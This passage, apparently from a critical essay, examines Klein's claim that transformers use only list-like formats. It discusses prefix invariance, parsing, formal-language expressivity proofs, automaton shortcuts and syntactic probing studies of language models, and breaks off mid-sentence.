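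He draws two conclusions from it. Each position can influence only itself and those after it, which puts the positions in a strict order, so the format is at least linear. He also thinks it is at most linear, because building a tree means attaching later words to earlier structure. His example is a pair of sentences:

To fish, you need a rod.

To fish, you are a giant.

The word "fish" is a verb in the sentence about the rod but a noun in the sentence about giants, which means that a fish would find you enormous. Only the words after "you" show whether it is a verb or a noun. By prefix invariance, the vectors at "fish" are the same in both sentences in every layer, so later words cannot change them.

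Klein deduces that the vectors stay the same, but he concedes that concluding from this that the model can't build a tree is "not an entirely knockdown argument." A model could build a tree without changing the earlier items if each later position carried information about the whole tree so far. Klein replies that the longer the text, the more each later position would have to hold, and since the same operations apply everywhere, all of them would have to cope with arbitrarily complex structures. He sees no obvious mechanism for this. His claim that masked transformers are limited to lists is therefore abductive, an inference to the best explanation of what we know, and much of its support is that nobody has a better idea of how they could build a tree.

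The extension to unmasked models is weaker still. Klein argues that, apart from the mask, there is no reason to think the two kinds of transformer work very differently, so both probably use lists. He compares masked models to a list that a program can follow in only one direction, and unmasked models to a list that it can follow in both. But prefix invariance was supposed to prevent trees, and BERT doesn't have it. In BERT, the later words "need a rod" can change the vector at "fish".

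### Masked models and the order of earlier words

Klein sees no mechanism partly because he takes masked transformers to be insensitive to the order of the tokens before the current one. He says this is why they, too, need positional encodings. His claim is true of the last position in a single-layer model, but false with two layers.

Consider the simplest possible case, in which each layer replaces every vector with the plain average of the vectors up to and including that position. The input is *a*, *b*, *c*, with no positional encodings. After one layer, the three positions hold

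*a*,  (*a* + *b*)/2,  (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3

The last of these would be the same for *b*, *a*, *c*. The second layer averages again, so the last position now holds

⅓ [*a* + (*a* + *b*)/2 + (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3] = (11*a* + 5*b* + 2*c*)/18

For the input *b*, *a*, *c*, the last position would hold (5*a* + 11*b* + 2*c*)/18. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the last position holds about (0.61, 0.28, 0.11) for the input *a*, *b*, *c* and (0.28, 0.61, 0.11) for *b*, *a*, *c*. Earlier words get larger numbers because the mask lets them into more of the averages, so one can read the order from the numbers.

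*Transformer Dissection* (2019) had already proved that masked attention is not equivariant. Irie points out that this isn't enough for a model to work out the order of its input, since a one-layer model isn't equivariant either and still can't do so at its last position. With more layers, a change at one position can affect every position after it. In 2019, Irie and colleagues trained language models with 12, 24 and 42 layers without positional encodings. These did slightly better than models with the original encodings, though two later groups found that they did slightly worse. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) notes that an unmasked model could not have succeeded without positional encodings.

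The example undermines Klein's view that the mask only discards results from a model that is otherwise insensitive to order, because stacking masked layers creates information that no single layer has. But the example shows only an order, not a tree, and Klein already grants that masked models have an order.

### Building a tree without going back

Programs that work out the structure of sentences, called parsers, often read from left to right and never revise an earlier step. A shift-reduce parser keeps its work on a stack. It can shift, which adds the next word to the end of the stack, or reduce, which joins the last two items into a phrase. Suppose the grammar has four rules:

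- article + noun → noun phrase
- preposition + noun phrase → prepositional phrase
- noun phrase + prepositional phrase → noun phrase
- noun phrase + verb → sentence

The parser then handles "The keys to the cabinet rust" like this:

| Word | Steps | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| the | shift | the |
| keys | shift, reduce | [the keys] |
| to | shift | [the keys], to |
| the | shift | [the keys], to, the |
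| cabinet | shift, reduce three times | [[the keys] [to [the cabinet]]] |
| rust | shift, reduce | [[[the keys] [to [the cabinet]]] rust] |

If the parser saved each row of this table as it went, it would never have to change an earlier row. It attaches "to the cabinet" to "the keys" by building a new phrase that contains the old one. The pair, Klein's main illustration of a format, works the same way. The operation cons joins two objects into a new one without changing either, and a program can build a tree of any size by repeating it. So we should expect prefix invariance from a tree built from left to right.

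Klein notes later in the paper that adding a symbol to an automaton's input never changes the states it has already gone through. His definition of an automaton allows for unbounded memory, so the point also holds for machines with a stack. It is true of people too, whose brain activity on first reading "fish" can't depend on words they haven't read yet. They may reinterpret "fish" afterwards, and a transformer can do the same at a later position.

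The parser in the table might have closed the phrase too early if the sentence had continued with "in the hall". Practical parsers avoid this by looking at the next word before they reduce, or by keeping several analyses until later words rule some out. A transformer could also keep several analyses of "To fish, you need a rod". The vector at "fish" would leave both readings open, and the vector at "rod" could record that the word at the second position is a verb. The model needs this information only at "rod" and later positions, because that is where it makes its next predictions.

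To keep track of the parse, a transformer could store the entire stack in the vector at the latest position, which is the demanding arrangement Klein has in mind. No single vector would need to hold as much if the transformer spread the tree over the positions instead. The vector at the last word of each phrase would record the phrase's type and the positions of its parts, and attention could fetch the parts when a later step needs them. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a pointer to any position takes only ten bits.

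For the sentence about the keys, four layers would be enough:

1. At "keys" and at "cabinet", attention looks one word back, finds "the", and records a noun phrase.
2. At "cabinet", it looks back to "to" and records a prepositional phrase.
3. At "cabinet", it looks back to "keys", which already holds a plural noun phrase, and records a larger plural noun phrase.
4. At "rust", it looks back to "cabinet" and records a sentence with a plural subject.

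No step uses information from later positions, so the scheme satisfies prefix invariance. Each position performs only a few simple operations, and the number of layers depends on the height of the tree, not on the number of words. This is only a sketch, and whether trained models do anything similar is an empirical question.

Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers*, prove that an idealised masked transformer can store a tree in much this way. Their case is logical formulas written with each connective after the two things it connects, so that "true or false" becomes "true false or". One of their formulas has eleven symbols:

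T F or T T or and F T or and

In ordinary notation this is ((T or F) and (T or T)) and (F or T). Each symbol has its own position in the residual stream. At every "and" or "or", a fixed number of layers records which connective it is and adds a pointer to each of the two parts it connects. Further layers then compute the truth values, starting with the three "or"s, because their parts are plain truth values, then the inner "and", and finally the outer "and".

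Following the two pointers is equivalent to applying car and cdr to a pair. A later layer can go from any connective to its left or right part, and a well-formed formula guarantees that both parts exist. By the operational definition, this is a tree, although every vector in it obeys prefix invariance. The proof relies on conditions that favor the transformer. Attention is restricted to the positions with the highest score, numerical precision grows with the length of the text, and the notation makes the structure much easier to find than it is in English. Still, the proof provides a mechanism, and Klein's objection was that none was in sight.

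### Limits on depth and length

The number of layers is a more serious constraint than prefix invariance. Each state of the stack in a shift-reduce parse depends on the one before it. In a transformer, a position can read only what earlier positions held when they entered the same layer, so a 12-layer model can't carry out a hundred such steps in sequence. It has to use shortcuts or process many phrases at once.

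Theorists study the limits of this using formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They usually ask whether a transformer can recognise a language, that is, tell which strings belong to it. Context-free languages are those generated by grammars like the one for "The keys to the cabinet rust", in which each rule specifies what a phrase may consist of. A common test case is the language of correctly nested brackets of several kinds, which includes "([])" but not "([)]".

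*Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) summarises a 2020 proof by Hahn that certain idealised transformers must fail on nested structures once the strings are long enough. In 2021 Yao and colleagues proved that self-attention can handle nested brackets up to any fixed depth, but a finite-state device can do that too. According to Jerad and colleagues, Hayakawa and Sato removed the depth limit in 2024 by showing that a fixed number of layers can recognise nested brackets of any number of kinds, if the precision of the numbers grows with the logarithm of the string's length. Precision helps because each position can then store exactly how many brackets are open, and the position of a closing bracket can attend to the most recent opening bracket at the same level.

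Some context-free languages are harder for transformers. No transformer with a fixed number of layers can decide whether a logical formula is true, unless two classes of problems called TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> are the same. Circuits of constant depth can solve the problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, while those in NC<sup>1</sup> may need a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists expect the classes to differ, but no one has proved it. Anthropic proved in November 2026 that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ, but the proof offers no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains.

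Jerad and colleagues work out what would be enough for a transformer to handle context-free languages in general. They let the transformer repeat some layers more times for longer inputs, and append blank tokens to give it extra positions to work in. The table shows how the numbers of repetitions and blank tokens grow with the number of words *N*, leaving out constant factors.

| Grammar | Repetitions | Blank tokens | Blank tokens for 20 words |
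|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | log *N* | *N*<sup>6</sup> | 64,000,000 |
| At most one parse per sentence | (log *N*)<sup>2</sup> | *N*<sup>3</sup> | 8,000 |
| At most one parse, and at most one phrase inside each phrase | log *N* | *N*<sup>2</sup> | 400 |

The number of repetitions stays small because the method can cut a tree in the middle instead of working up from the bottom. Every tree has a point where a cut leaves no piece larger than about half the whole, so repeated cutting reduces a tree with a thousand nodes to single nodes in about ten rounds. But some pieces are then phrases with a gap, such as "the keys to ___ rust". Identifying such a piece takes four numbers, for the start and end of the piece and of its gap. That makes about *N*<sup>4</sup> possible pieces, each with about *N*<sup>2</sup> places for the next cut. When a sentence can have only one parse, the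 transformer has fewer alternatives to track.

English has many ambiguous sentences, so the row with the largest requirements applies if the aim is to recognise every sentence that a grammar allows, at any length. These amounts are sufficient, but a method that needs less may exist. In experiments by Jerad and colleagues, repeating layers raised the best accuracy on logical formulas of the kind above from 67 to 75 percent, but the gains on most other languages were only a few points.

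People don't handle unlimited nesting either, so results for limited depth may be a better guide to ordinary language. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct transformers that predict the possible next words for grammars in which no phrase can contain another of its own kind and all trees have the same height. Lower layers identify small phrases and higher layers combine them. No position attends to later ones, so these models also have prefix invariance. The number of layers grows in proportion to the tree height, and the number of neurons grows with the number of tree shapes and the square of the number of rules. Since such a grammar generates finitely many sentences, a transformer could instead memorise them all, but it would need exponentially more neurons. The main weakness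 of the construction is that the number of tree shapes could be enormous for real English.

None of this shows that a transformer would learn such a solution in training. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld trained small transformers on strings such as aabbbcccdd, which have as many c's as b's and as many d's as a's, so that the dependencies nest. At each position, the model predicted which letters could come next. Transformers with the original positional encodings got 99.8 percent of strings completely right when there were up to 50 of each letter, but only 6.5 percent when one or both of the counts were between 51 and 100. Without positional encodings, the figures were 100 and 98 percent, but accuracy fell to 23 percent for counts between 101 and 150. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, got every string right at all three lengths. The results were similar when the dependencies crossed, as they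 do in some Swiss German clauses, except that the LSTMs also made some errors at the greatest length.

A format in Klein's sense comes with guarantees that hold without exception, and a model that fails at 60 letters after training on 50 has no such guarantee. In that respect the experiment supports his suspicion that trained transformers use something less than the structured solution. But removing the positional encodings raised accuracy on longer strings from 6.5 to 98 percent, so the failure was due more to the encodings than to the mask. The task also doesn't require a tree, because a model can solve it by counting letters, and Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld found signs of counting in the representations for some of their languages. In general, a proof that a transformer recognises a context-free language supports the claim that it can hold trees only if the construction builds them, as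 in the proofs with pointers and phrases.

### Could people manage with lists too?

Klein doesn't think people need only lists, even if transformers really do so much with them. Besides the evidence for richer formats in people, he gives two reasons. First, brains have to save energy, and a good format lets a system do more with fewer resources. Second, he suspects that transformers are powerful because they do without structured representations. Earlier networks for images had a built-in preference for neighbouring pixels, and recurrent networks were built to process their input in sequence. These features helped in one domain but hindered learning in others. A transformer has few of them, so it can learn whatever structure its data have.

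The point about energy is plausible, but training also rewards efficient use of weights, because a limited number of them has to handle all of the text. If structured formats can do more with fewer weights, training would tend to favour them. The point about generality is hard to reconcile with Klein's own account of format. He cites work suggesting that the early layers of image transformers learn to do roughly what the older networks did by design, combining each patch of an image with its neighbours. He describes this as capturing the structure of the domain in the transformer's operations instead of its format. But he defines a format by its operations and what they preserve. By that definition, a network that reliably treats patches as having neighbours above, below and on either side is using a grid, which is a supralinear format.

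These points bear on whether Klein avoids the redescription fallacy, which is denying that a system has some capacity because its workings can be described in simpler terms, such as linear algebra or predicting the next token. Klein points out that, by the same reasoning, computers don't do linear algebra, because they are just logic gates, and people don't think, because their brains are just sloshing chemicals. He offers the focus on invariants as a more principled way to decide what transformers do.

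Prefix invariance is a real constraint on what a model can do, however one describes the model. GPT can't revise its vector at "fish" after reading "rod". The inference from this constraint to list-like formats is less secure, because it relies on every basic operation treating all positions alike. A computer's memory chips also treat every cell alike, but programs such as NetworkX still build graphs in them by storing the addresses of some cells in others. Klein doesn't quite commit the fallacy of ruling out other formats because the basic operations are uniform, since he allows for derived formats and presents his conclusion as the best explanation, open to correction. But in a transformer, the learned weights would have to contain the procedures that build and maintain a derived format, and an argument from the architecture alone can't establish whether they do.

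## Predicting text by emulating a structured process

If transformers have only list-like formats, it is puzzling that they can write grammatical text. Klein suggests that they emulate a machine that could have produced the text one step at a time, and that emulating the machine takes much less structure than the machine itself may have. Klein calls this suggestion speculative. It starts from an observation about the output of the first GPT.

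Given "when lions eat humans they get a bad", the model's top predictions at the eight positions were "he and their . do a little feeling". The model is trained to predict the next word at every position, so each output is a guess at what follows the words up to that point, and only the last, "feeling", continues the full text. This makes the sequence less odd as language than Klein finds it. Klein also considers it natural as a record of a machine's states, but a program that built a complete parse tree at every word would produce the same kind of sequence, so the output doesn't favour Klein's account. Support for that account comes instead from the theory of automata.

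### Automata and their states

A finite automaton is a finite-state device like the ones Chomsky studied. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and a fixed rule δ determines its next state from its current state *q* and the next symbol σ:

*q*<sub>t</sub> = δ(*q*<sub>t−1</sub>, σ<sub>t</sub>)

A running marker for the subject's number is one example. For any automaton *A*, Klein defines a function *f*<sub>A</sub> that takes an input string and returns the sequence of states *A* goes through. One can often calculate this sequence without running *A*.

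Klein's example is a reset automaton with two states, on and off. It goes to "off" when it reads 0 and to "on" when it reads 1, whatever its previous state. For the input 0110, the sequence of states is off, on, on, off. The automaton takes four steps to produce this sequence. A system that processes all the symbols at once can produce it in one step, replacing every 0 with "off" and every 1 with "on".

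Parity is harder. The state records whether the number of ones so far is even or odd, so it depends on the whole string up to that point. But a system can still find all the states at once by counting the ones and taking the remainder after division by two:

| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Remainder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
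| State | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |

A transformer can do this in one layer. If attention gives equal weight to every position so far, it produces the fraction of ones, and multiplying by the number of positions gives the count. If three of the first four symbols are ones, the count is 0.75 × 4 = 3. The small network in the same layer then computes the remainder.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call such solutions shortcuts. A shortcut gives the right state at every position using a number of layers that grows more slowly than the length of the string.

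### How many layers a shortcut needs

Liu and colleagues prove that about log *T* layers are enough to simulate any finite automaton on *T* symbols, whereas the obvious method uses one layer per symbol. Their method treats each symbol as a function from states to states. In the parity example, 1 means "flip" and 0 means "keep", and two flips in a row combine into "keep". With eight symbols, the first round combines neighbouring pairs to leave four functions, the second leaves two, and the third leaves one, which the network applies to the starting state. Doubling the length adds one round, so 1,000 symbols take about ten rounds and a million take about 20.

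For some automata, the number of layers a transformer needs doesn't depend on the length of the input. Suppose there are three cups in a row, and each move either swaps the last two or takes the last cup and puts it at the front. An observer can tell which of the six possible arrangements the cups are in by keeping two counters. One records whether the number of swaps so far is odd. The other counts the moves to the front, going back to zero after two. After an odd number of swaps, a move to the front has the reverse effect, so the second counter goes down instead of up. One transformer layer can compute the first counter at every position, and the next layer can compute the second, however many moves there are.

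The counters form a cascade, in which each automaton reads the input and the states of the automata before it. According to the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, any finite automaton can be emulated by a cascade of simple automata, each of which either resets its state or permutes its states. If the permuting parts break down into counters, as they do for three cups, the original automaton is solvable. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can simulate any solvable automaton with a number of layers that depends only on the automaton's number of states.

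An automaton that tracks five cups is not solvable if the cups can be rearranged in any way. For such automata, no fixed number of layers is enough at every sequence length (given limits on width and numerical precision), unless TC<sup>0</sup> equals NC<sup>1</sup>, the same unproved condition that applies to logical formulas. This rules out only fixed-depth shortcuts, although Klein takes it to rule out all shortcuts. The general method still works, and needs about seven rounds for 100 moves.

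The number of states is a more serious obstacle for Klein's account. The general method needs vectors with about as many entries as the automaton has states. Suppose an automaton that produces English tracks 20 independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether the subject is plural and whether a quotation is still open. It then has 2<sup>20</sup> states, or about a million, while the first GPT's vectors have 768 entries. Twenty entries would be enough if each fact had its own. A transformer of realistic size could therefore emulate the automaton by representing each fact separately, but its representations would then already have some structure. The transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on five processes at once did represent a separate belief state for each process.

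### What trained transformers learn

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata to see whether training finds shortcuts. The models read random strings of 100 symbols and had to output the automaton's state after each symbol. Training used at most a million strings out of at least 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>), so memorising them would not have helped. For every automaton, including rearrangements of five objects, the best of 20 runs scored over 99 percent on new strings. But training was unstable, and results varied widely between runs.

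A model that computes parity by counting should fail on counts it has never seen, because nothing forces its small network to extend the even-odd pattern to them. Training on random strings would rarely show it high counts, since fewer than one in a million strings of 100 symbols contains more than 75 ones. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on parity dropped, as expected, when they changed how common the ones were, and dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Recurrent LSTMs made no errors on these tests.

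Transformers also kept perfect accuracy when Liu and colleagues trained them to write out each state as a token before the next and made attention favour recent positions. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) explains that a single layer is enough for this because attention fetches the current state and the matching input symbol, and the small network applies the transition rule. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can find step-by-step solutions for certain tasks of this kind. How far these solutions extend to longer inputs depends on the task's algebraic structure.

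A model that can't write out the steps could reach high accuracy by different methods. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models, some of them already pretrained on text, to follow rearrangements of three or five objects over 100 moves. They used linear probes to find the earliest layer from which they could read each arrangement. The number of readable arrangements should grow by one with each layer if a model works step by step, but double with each layer if it combines neighbouring moves. The growth they found roughly matched the second pattern.

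They also changed the first move in a sequence, then restored the original vectors over the beginning of the text to see when the original answer came back. The stretch they had to restore grew exponentially with layer depth. This too fits a model that combines ever longer runs of moves.

All the models Li and colleagues analysed in this way used one of two methods. Some combined moves as in the general proof. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd, then combined moves to find the rest of the answer. The order of the training examples alone could decide which method a model learned. Both methods worked up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, though models that only combined moves tended to generalise better. The researchers found no sign of step-by-step simulation, or of a purely fixed-depth method, even for three objects, where such a method exists.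 *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats when training favours such algebraic shortcuts as an open question.

More steps don't necessarily fix the failure on long inputs. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. One transformer in these tests reused its layers once for every symbol, so it had as many steps as the automaton, but its accuracy still fell from 68.2 percent at length 40 to zero at length 1,000. On easier tasks, the transformers got at most three strings in a thousand right beyond the training length.

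Klein infers that a transformer trained on natural language learns an efficient way to calculate the states of an automaton that could have produced the text. This goes well beyond the experiments, because most of them included the state after every symbol in the training data, and ordinary text has no such labels. Liu and colleagues did get good results with partial information. For example, their models learned about nested brackets from only the top item of the stack. But when they revealed the full state at only a few positions, transformers sometimes failed to learn to track five objects, while LSTMs still succeeded. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either of their two methods to follow situations described in ordinary language.

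### The lookup table

For strings of limited length, as Klein points out, a trivial automaton would be enough. It has a separate state for every possible string, which makes it equivalent to a lookup table. With *t* tokens and *n* positions there are *t*<sup>n</sup> strings. (Klein's text has the base and the exponent the wrong way round.) For 50,000 tokens and ten positions, that is

50,000<sup>10</sup> ≈ 10<sup>47</sup>

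Llama 3.1 405B has about 4 × 10<sup>11</sup> weights. If each weight could store the entry for one string, the model would cover fewer than one string in 10<sup>35</sup>.

In a 1981 thought experiment, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine of this kind that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could say in a conversation of limited length, so it could pass for a human just by looking up its answers. Block argued that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself. The example also shows that no finite amount of correct text proves by itself that its source has a structured format.

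But whoever fills in the table has to know which replies make sense. Nobody fills in a table for a transformer. It has to predict strings that never occurred in its training text, and a table copied from that text would have no entry for them. A transformer that predicts them well must have a more general method, and Klein proposes that shortcuts provide it.

### From automata to the corpus

Klein calls transformers models of the corpus because, in his view, they only produce each word based on the earlier ones, without the structured formats people use.

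On this view, a corpus provides examples and also shows which changes are allowed, such as how a sentence can continue and which synonyms fit where. Klein borrows the term "discourse machine" from Stephen Owen, a scholar of Chinese literature, who used it for the rules by which classical Chinese writers expanded an opening statement. A modern example is a university email about delayed microphones for hybrid classrooms, which should be ponderous and indirect because any innovation would arouse suspicion. Klein adds that people also write a lot of text like this without deep understanding.

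Klein argues that producing words in this way needs only linear formats, because an automaton goes through its states one after another. But the order of the states doesn't determine what each state contains. A shift-reduce parser also goes through its states in order, and each state is a stack that may hold trees, so its *f*<sub>A</sub> is a list of stacks of trees. Such a parser is a finite automaton only if its stack has a maximum size, but Klein's argument concerns strings of limited length, and he expects similar results for automata with bounded memory.

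He also thinks transformers are well suited to emulating finite automata because neither has any memory. This is misleading, because a transformer keeps its vectors for all earlier positions and can attend to any of them. To repeat ten tokens in reverse order, a finite automaton needs a different state for each of the 10<sup>47</sup> strings it might have read. A transformer can look back at the last token, then the one before it, and so on.

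### When an emulated tree is a tree

Klein says that a machine can emulate a structured automaton "almost entirely at the level of representational content." The emulator would then represent facts about a tree without having a tree, just as the sentence "This phrase has two parts" describes a structure it doesn't share. Yet he counts a NetworkX graph as a real derived format, although it consists of lookup tables and procedures, and a program could emulate a parser in the same way, with tables of phrases and their parts. Klein doesn't explain why the graph would count as format and the emulated tree only as content.

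His definition of emulation helps to separate the two. One automaton *Y* emulates another, *X*, if some translation φ turns states of *Y* into states of *X* so that, for every symbol σ,

φ(δ<sub>Y</sub>(*q*, σ)) = δ<sub>X</sub>(φ(*q*), σ)

Reading the symbol first gives the same result as translating first. A counter of ones emulates the parity automaton in this sense, with "take the remainder after dividing by 2" as the translation. From a count of 3, reading a 1 gives 4, which translates to "even". Translating 3 first gives "odd", and reading a 1 then changes it to "even".

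The equation guarantees only one kind of operation, reading the next symbol. A tree also needs operations for joining two parts, retrieving a part and replacing a part. So an emulated tree becomes a derived format when the system also has these operations, they preserve the right things, and later steps rely on them.

A table like Block's fails this test. It may have the entry "are" for both "The keys to the cabinet" and "The roses in the vase", but no operation retrieves the subject from either. A system that uses tables could still pass. Someone could number all the trees up to a certain size and add three more tables, one for joining two trees and two for retrieving the parts. If the system used these tables and they satisfied the condition for pairs, its numbers would work as trees, just as 72 can work as a pair.

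A full simulation passes the test if it stores pointers from each phrase to its parts, as the transformers that Jerad and colleagues constructed do for logical formulas. This holds even if we call the process emulation.

A shortcut may or may not share the format of the process it emulates. The two counters for the cups give the right arrangement after any series of moves. But to put a particular cup in the middle, a system would have to work out the arrangement, change it, and convert the result back into counters. So the counters have a different format from a row of cups. Similarly, a shortcut for a parser could predict every verb correctly without making any phrase available as a unit.

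A shortcut may even contain a tree that doesn't match the sentence's grammatical structure. The method of combining neighbours groups "The keys to the cabinet rust" into "the keys", "to the" and "cabinet rust", then joins these into longer stretches. It groups words only by position, so the tree reflects the order of the computation and includes "cabinet rust", which is not a phrase. Li and colleagues found attention patterns of roughly this shape in the later layers of some of their models.

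The test is inconclusive for some systems, such as a model that combines moves correctly up to about 100 and then fails. The model might be like the eight-digit calculator, whose procedure would also work with more digits, or like a parity model that has memorised which counts are odd and has no procedure to extend. The experiments by Li and colleagues don't settle this, since they don't show whether the learned way of combining moves would keep working if the network had another layer.

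The definition is also unclear about operations that a network never uses. NetworkX has a function for removing an edge even if no program ever calls it. A trained network has no such list of functions, only weights and what they compute. Suppose its vectors would let a later layer retrieve "the cabinet" as a unit, but its predictions depend only on whether the subject is plural. If a researcher alters a vector and the network retrieves the phrase, the definition doesn't settle whether the network already had that operation or the researcher supplied it.

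## What has been found inside language models

Researchers can test whether a trained model treats a phrase as a unit by measuring which words it assigns higher probability, reading its activations with a probe, or changing the activations and observing the effect on its output. Word probabilities are the easiest to compare with people's preferences, but they reveal the least about the format of the representation.

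### Agreement in nested sentences

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, a left-to-right transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. They used sentences with one subject and verb inside another, such as "The keys that the man holds are ...", and a version three words longer, "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...". At each verb they compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms, so guessing would be wrong half the time.

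In the short sentences, the models made almost no errors at the inner verb. In the long ones, all four did worse than chance at that verb, but only when a singular inner subject had plural nouns on both sides. For example, after "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they preferred "hold" to "holds". They stayed above chance at the outer verb, although it is further from its subject. The published version of the study, from 2022, also covered RoBERTa, which is related to BERT and has no mask. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that RoBERTa's accuracy dropped in the same way, so the mask can't be the whole explanation.

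This result bears on format because a model that reliably used a tree would still choose "holds" in the long sentences, where "cabinets" is only part of a phrase that modifies "man". The short sentences show that the models register the number of the inner subject. But people also find the inner verb harder than the outer one, though they stay above chance. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) had already found that a recurrent network's errors partly resembled people's, and that the network could handle only one level of nesting. The human results come from this earlier line of work, which used Italian sentences, whereas GPT-2 was tested on English ones.

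Lampinen objected in 2024 that the comparison was unfair because people in such experiments get instructions and the models got none. Lappin reports that Lampinen put example sentences before each test sentence and tried two sizes of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model. With two examples, the version with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex sentences. The version with 70 billion did better than people on almost all of them, and both versions improved with eight examples.

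A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so these models must already have been able to keep the two subjects apart. This undermines the argument that GPT-2's errors show a lack of trees in transformers generally. But it isn't evidence for trees either, because a stack containing only "singular" and "plural" entries would give the same answers. Lampinen's result is therefore mainly evidence about what the models represent, rather than the format they use.

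Murphy and colleagues asked models to suppose that "glart" means both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing, and then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald doubt that the test is fair, because they are professional linguists and weren't sure how to answer, but Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, gave the intended answer when they tried it. They add that a model may answer explicit questions about grammar with a different system from the one it uses to write ordinary text. If so, a right answer is weak evidence of how the model handles subjects and verbs when it writes.

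### Judging sentences with pictures

People can also rate how natural a sentence sounds. To compare a model's probabilities with these ratings, researchers have to correct for the fact that long sentences and rare words are improbable even when nothing is wrong with them. One score that Lappin describes does this as follows:

SLOR = (log P(sentence) − log P(words taken separately)) / number of words

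With such corrections, a recurrent network's scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.53 in a 2017 study by Lau and colleagues. In 2020, the scores of BERT and a similar model correlated with people's ratings at 0.70 to 0.74. The best model in a 2026 study by Jang and colleagues reached 0.89, but that study prompted models for ratings directly and used a different measure of correlation.

When sentences follow other text, people rate the least acceptable ones higher and the most acceptable ones lower, so the ratings bunch together. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) proposes two causes. Reading the context takes effort, which leaves less attention for the sentence, and a relevant context makes any sentence seem more acceptable. The first cause should operate even when the context is irrelevant, and the ratings do bunch together then too.

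When Jang and colleagues replaced the text with pictures, people's ratings hardly bunched at all, but the models' ratings did. They suggest that people can easily ignore a picture when they judge a sentence, whereas models have learned to treat it as part of the context. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) found a similar contrast for single words. Pictures made models' ratings of abstract words less like people's, while people who saw pictures showed no comparable decline.

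These differences in processing are real, but they concern which information affects a judgement. Two people could represent a sentence with the same tree and still differ in how much a picture distracts them. So the effect is not good evidence about the grammatical content or format of the models' representations.

### Trees in the distances between vectors

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for trees in the geometry of activations. They used dependency trees, in which words attach directly to other words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, "are" is linked to "keys", "keys" to "to", and "to" to "cabinet". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them, so "are" is one link from "keys" and three from "cabinet", although "cabinet" is right next to it in the text.

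Let *h*<sub>i</sub> be the activation vector at word *i*. The probe is a single table of weights *B*, the same for every sentence, chosen so that

tree distance between *i* and *j* ≈ ‖*B*(*h*<sub>i</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub>)‖²

The right-hand side is the squared length of the difference between the two vectors after *B* has picked out the relevant directions. A small example shows why squaring helps. Give each link in the tree its own direction:

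| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| keys | (0, 0, 0) |
| are | (1, 0, 0) |
| to | (0, 1, 0) |
| cabinet | (0, 1, 1) |

The squared distance from "are" to "cabinet" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is the number of links between the two words. The ordinary distance is about 1.7. The same construction works for any tree if there are enough dimensions.

A program turns the distances back into a tree by finding the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Hewitt and Manning found suitable weights for BERT and for ELMo, an older recurrent model, but not for baselines such as word vectors that ignore context. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) reports that the correlation between the probe's distances and the true ones is 0.85 for GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, and the same for the smaller of the two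 standard BERT models.

The recovered trees have errors. Some in Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* attach "the" to a verb, which no ordinary parser would do. But the subject and verb stay close together in the recovered distances even when several plural nouns stand between them or the verb doesn't agree with its subject in number. The distances leave out the direction and type of each link, such as whether a noun is the subject or object of its verb. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) addresses this omission, and *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting "polar probe", which recovers direction and type from the activations.

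Researchers are still refining the method. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) scores each of 42 types of link separately, because a good average can hide a type that the probe rarely recovers. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) fits the probe to ordinary dependency trees, then uses it to look for distinctions that minimalist syntax makes between clauses.

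The structural probe extracts much of the information in a parse tree with a simple method, which is good evidence that the activations contain that information but weaker evidence about its format. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) found that a simple parser trained on the same activations recovered the links between words better than the probe in seven of nine languages. Squared distance may therefore be just one convenient way of extracting the tree.

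Nor does the probe show that later layers use the distances, though they could. The squared distance expands to

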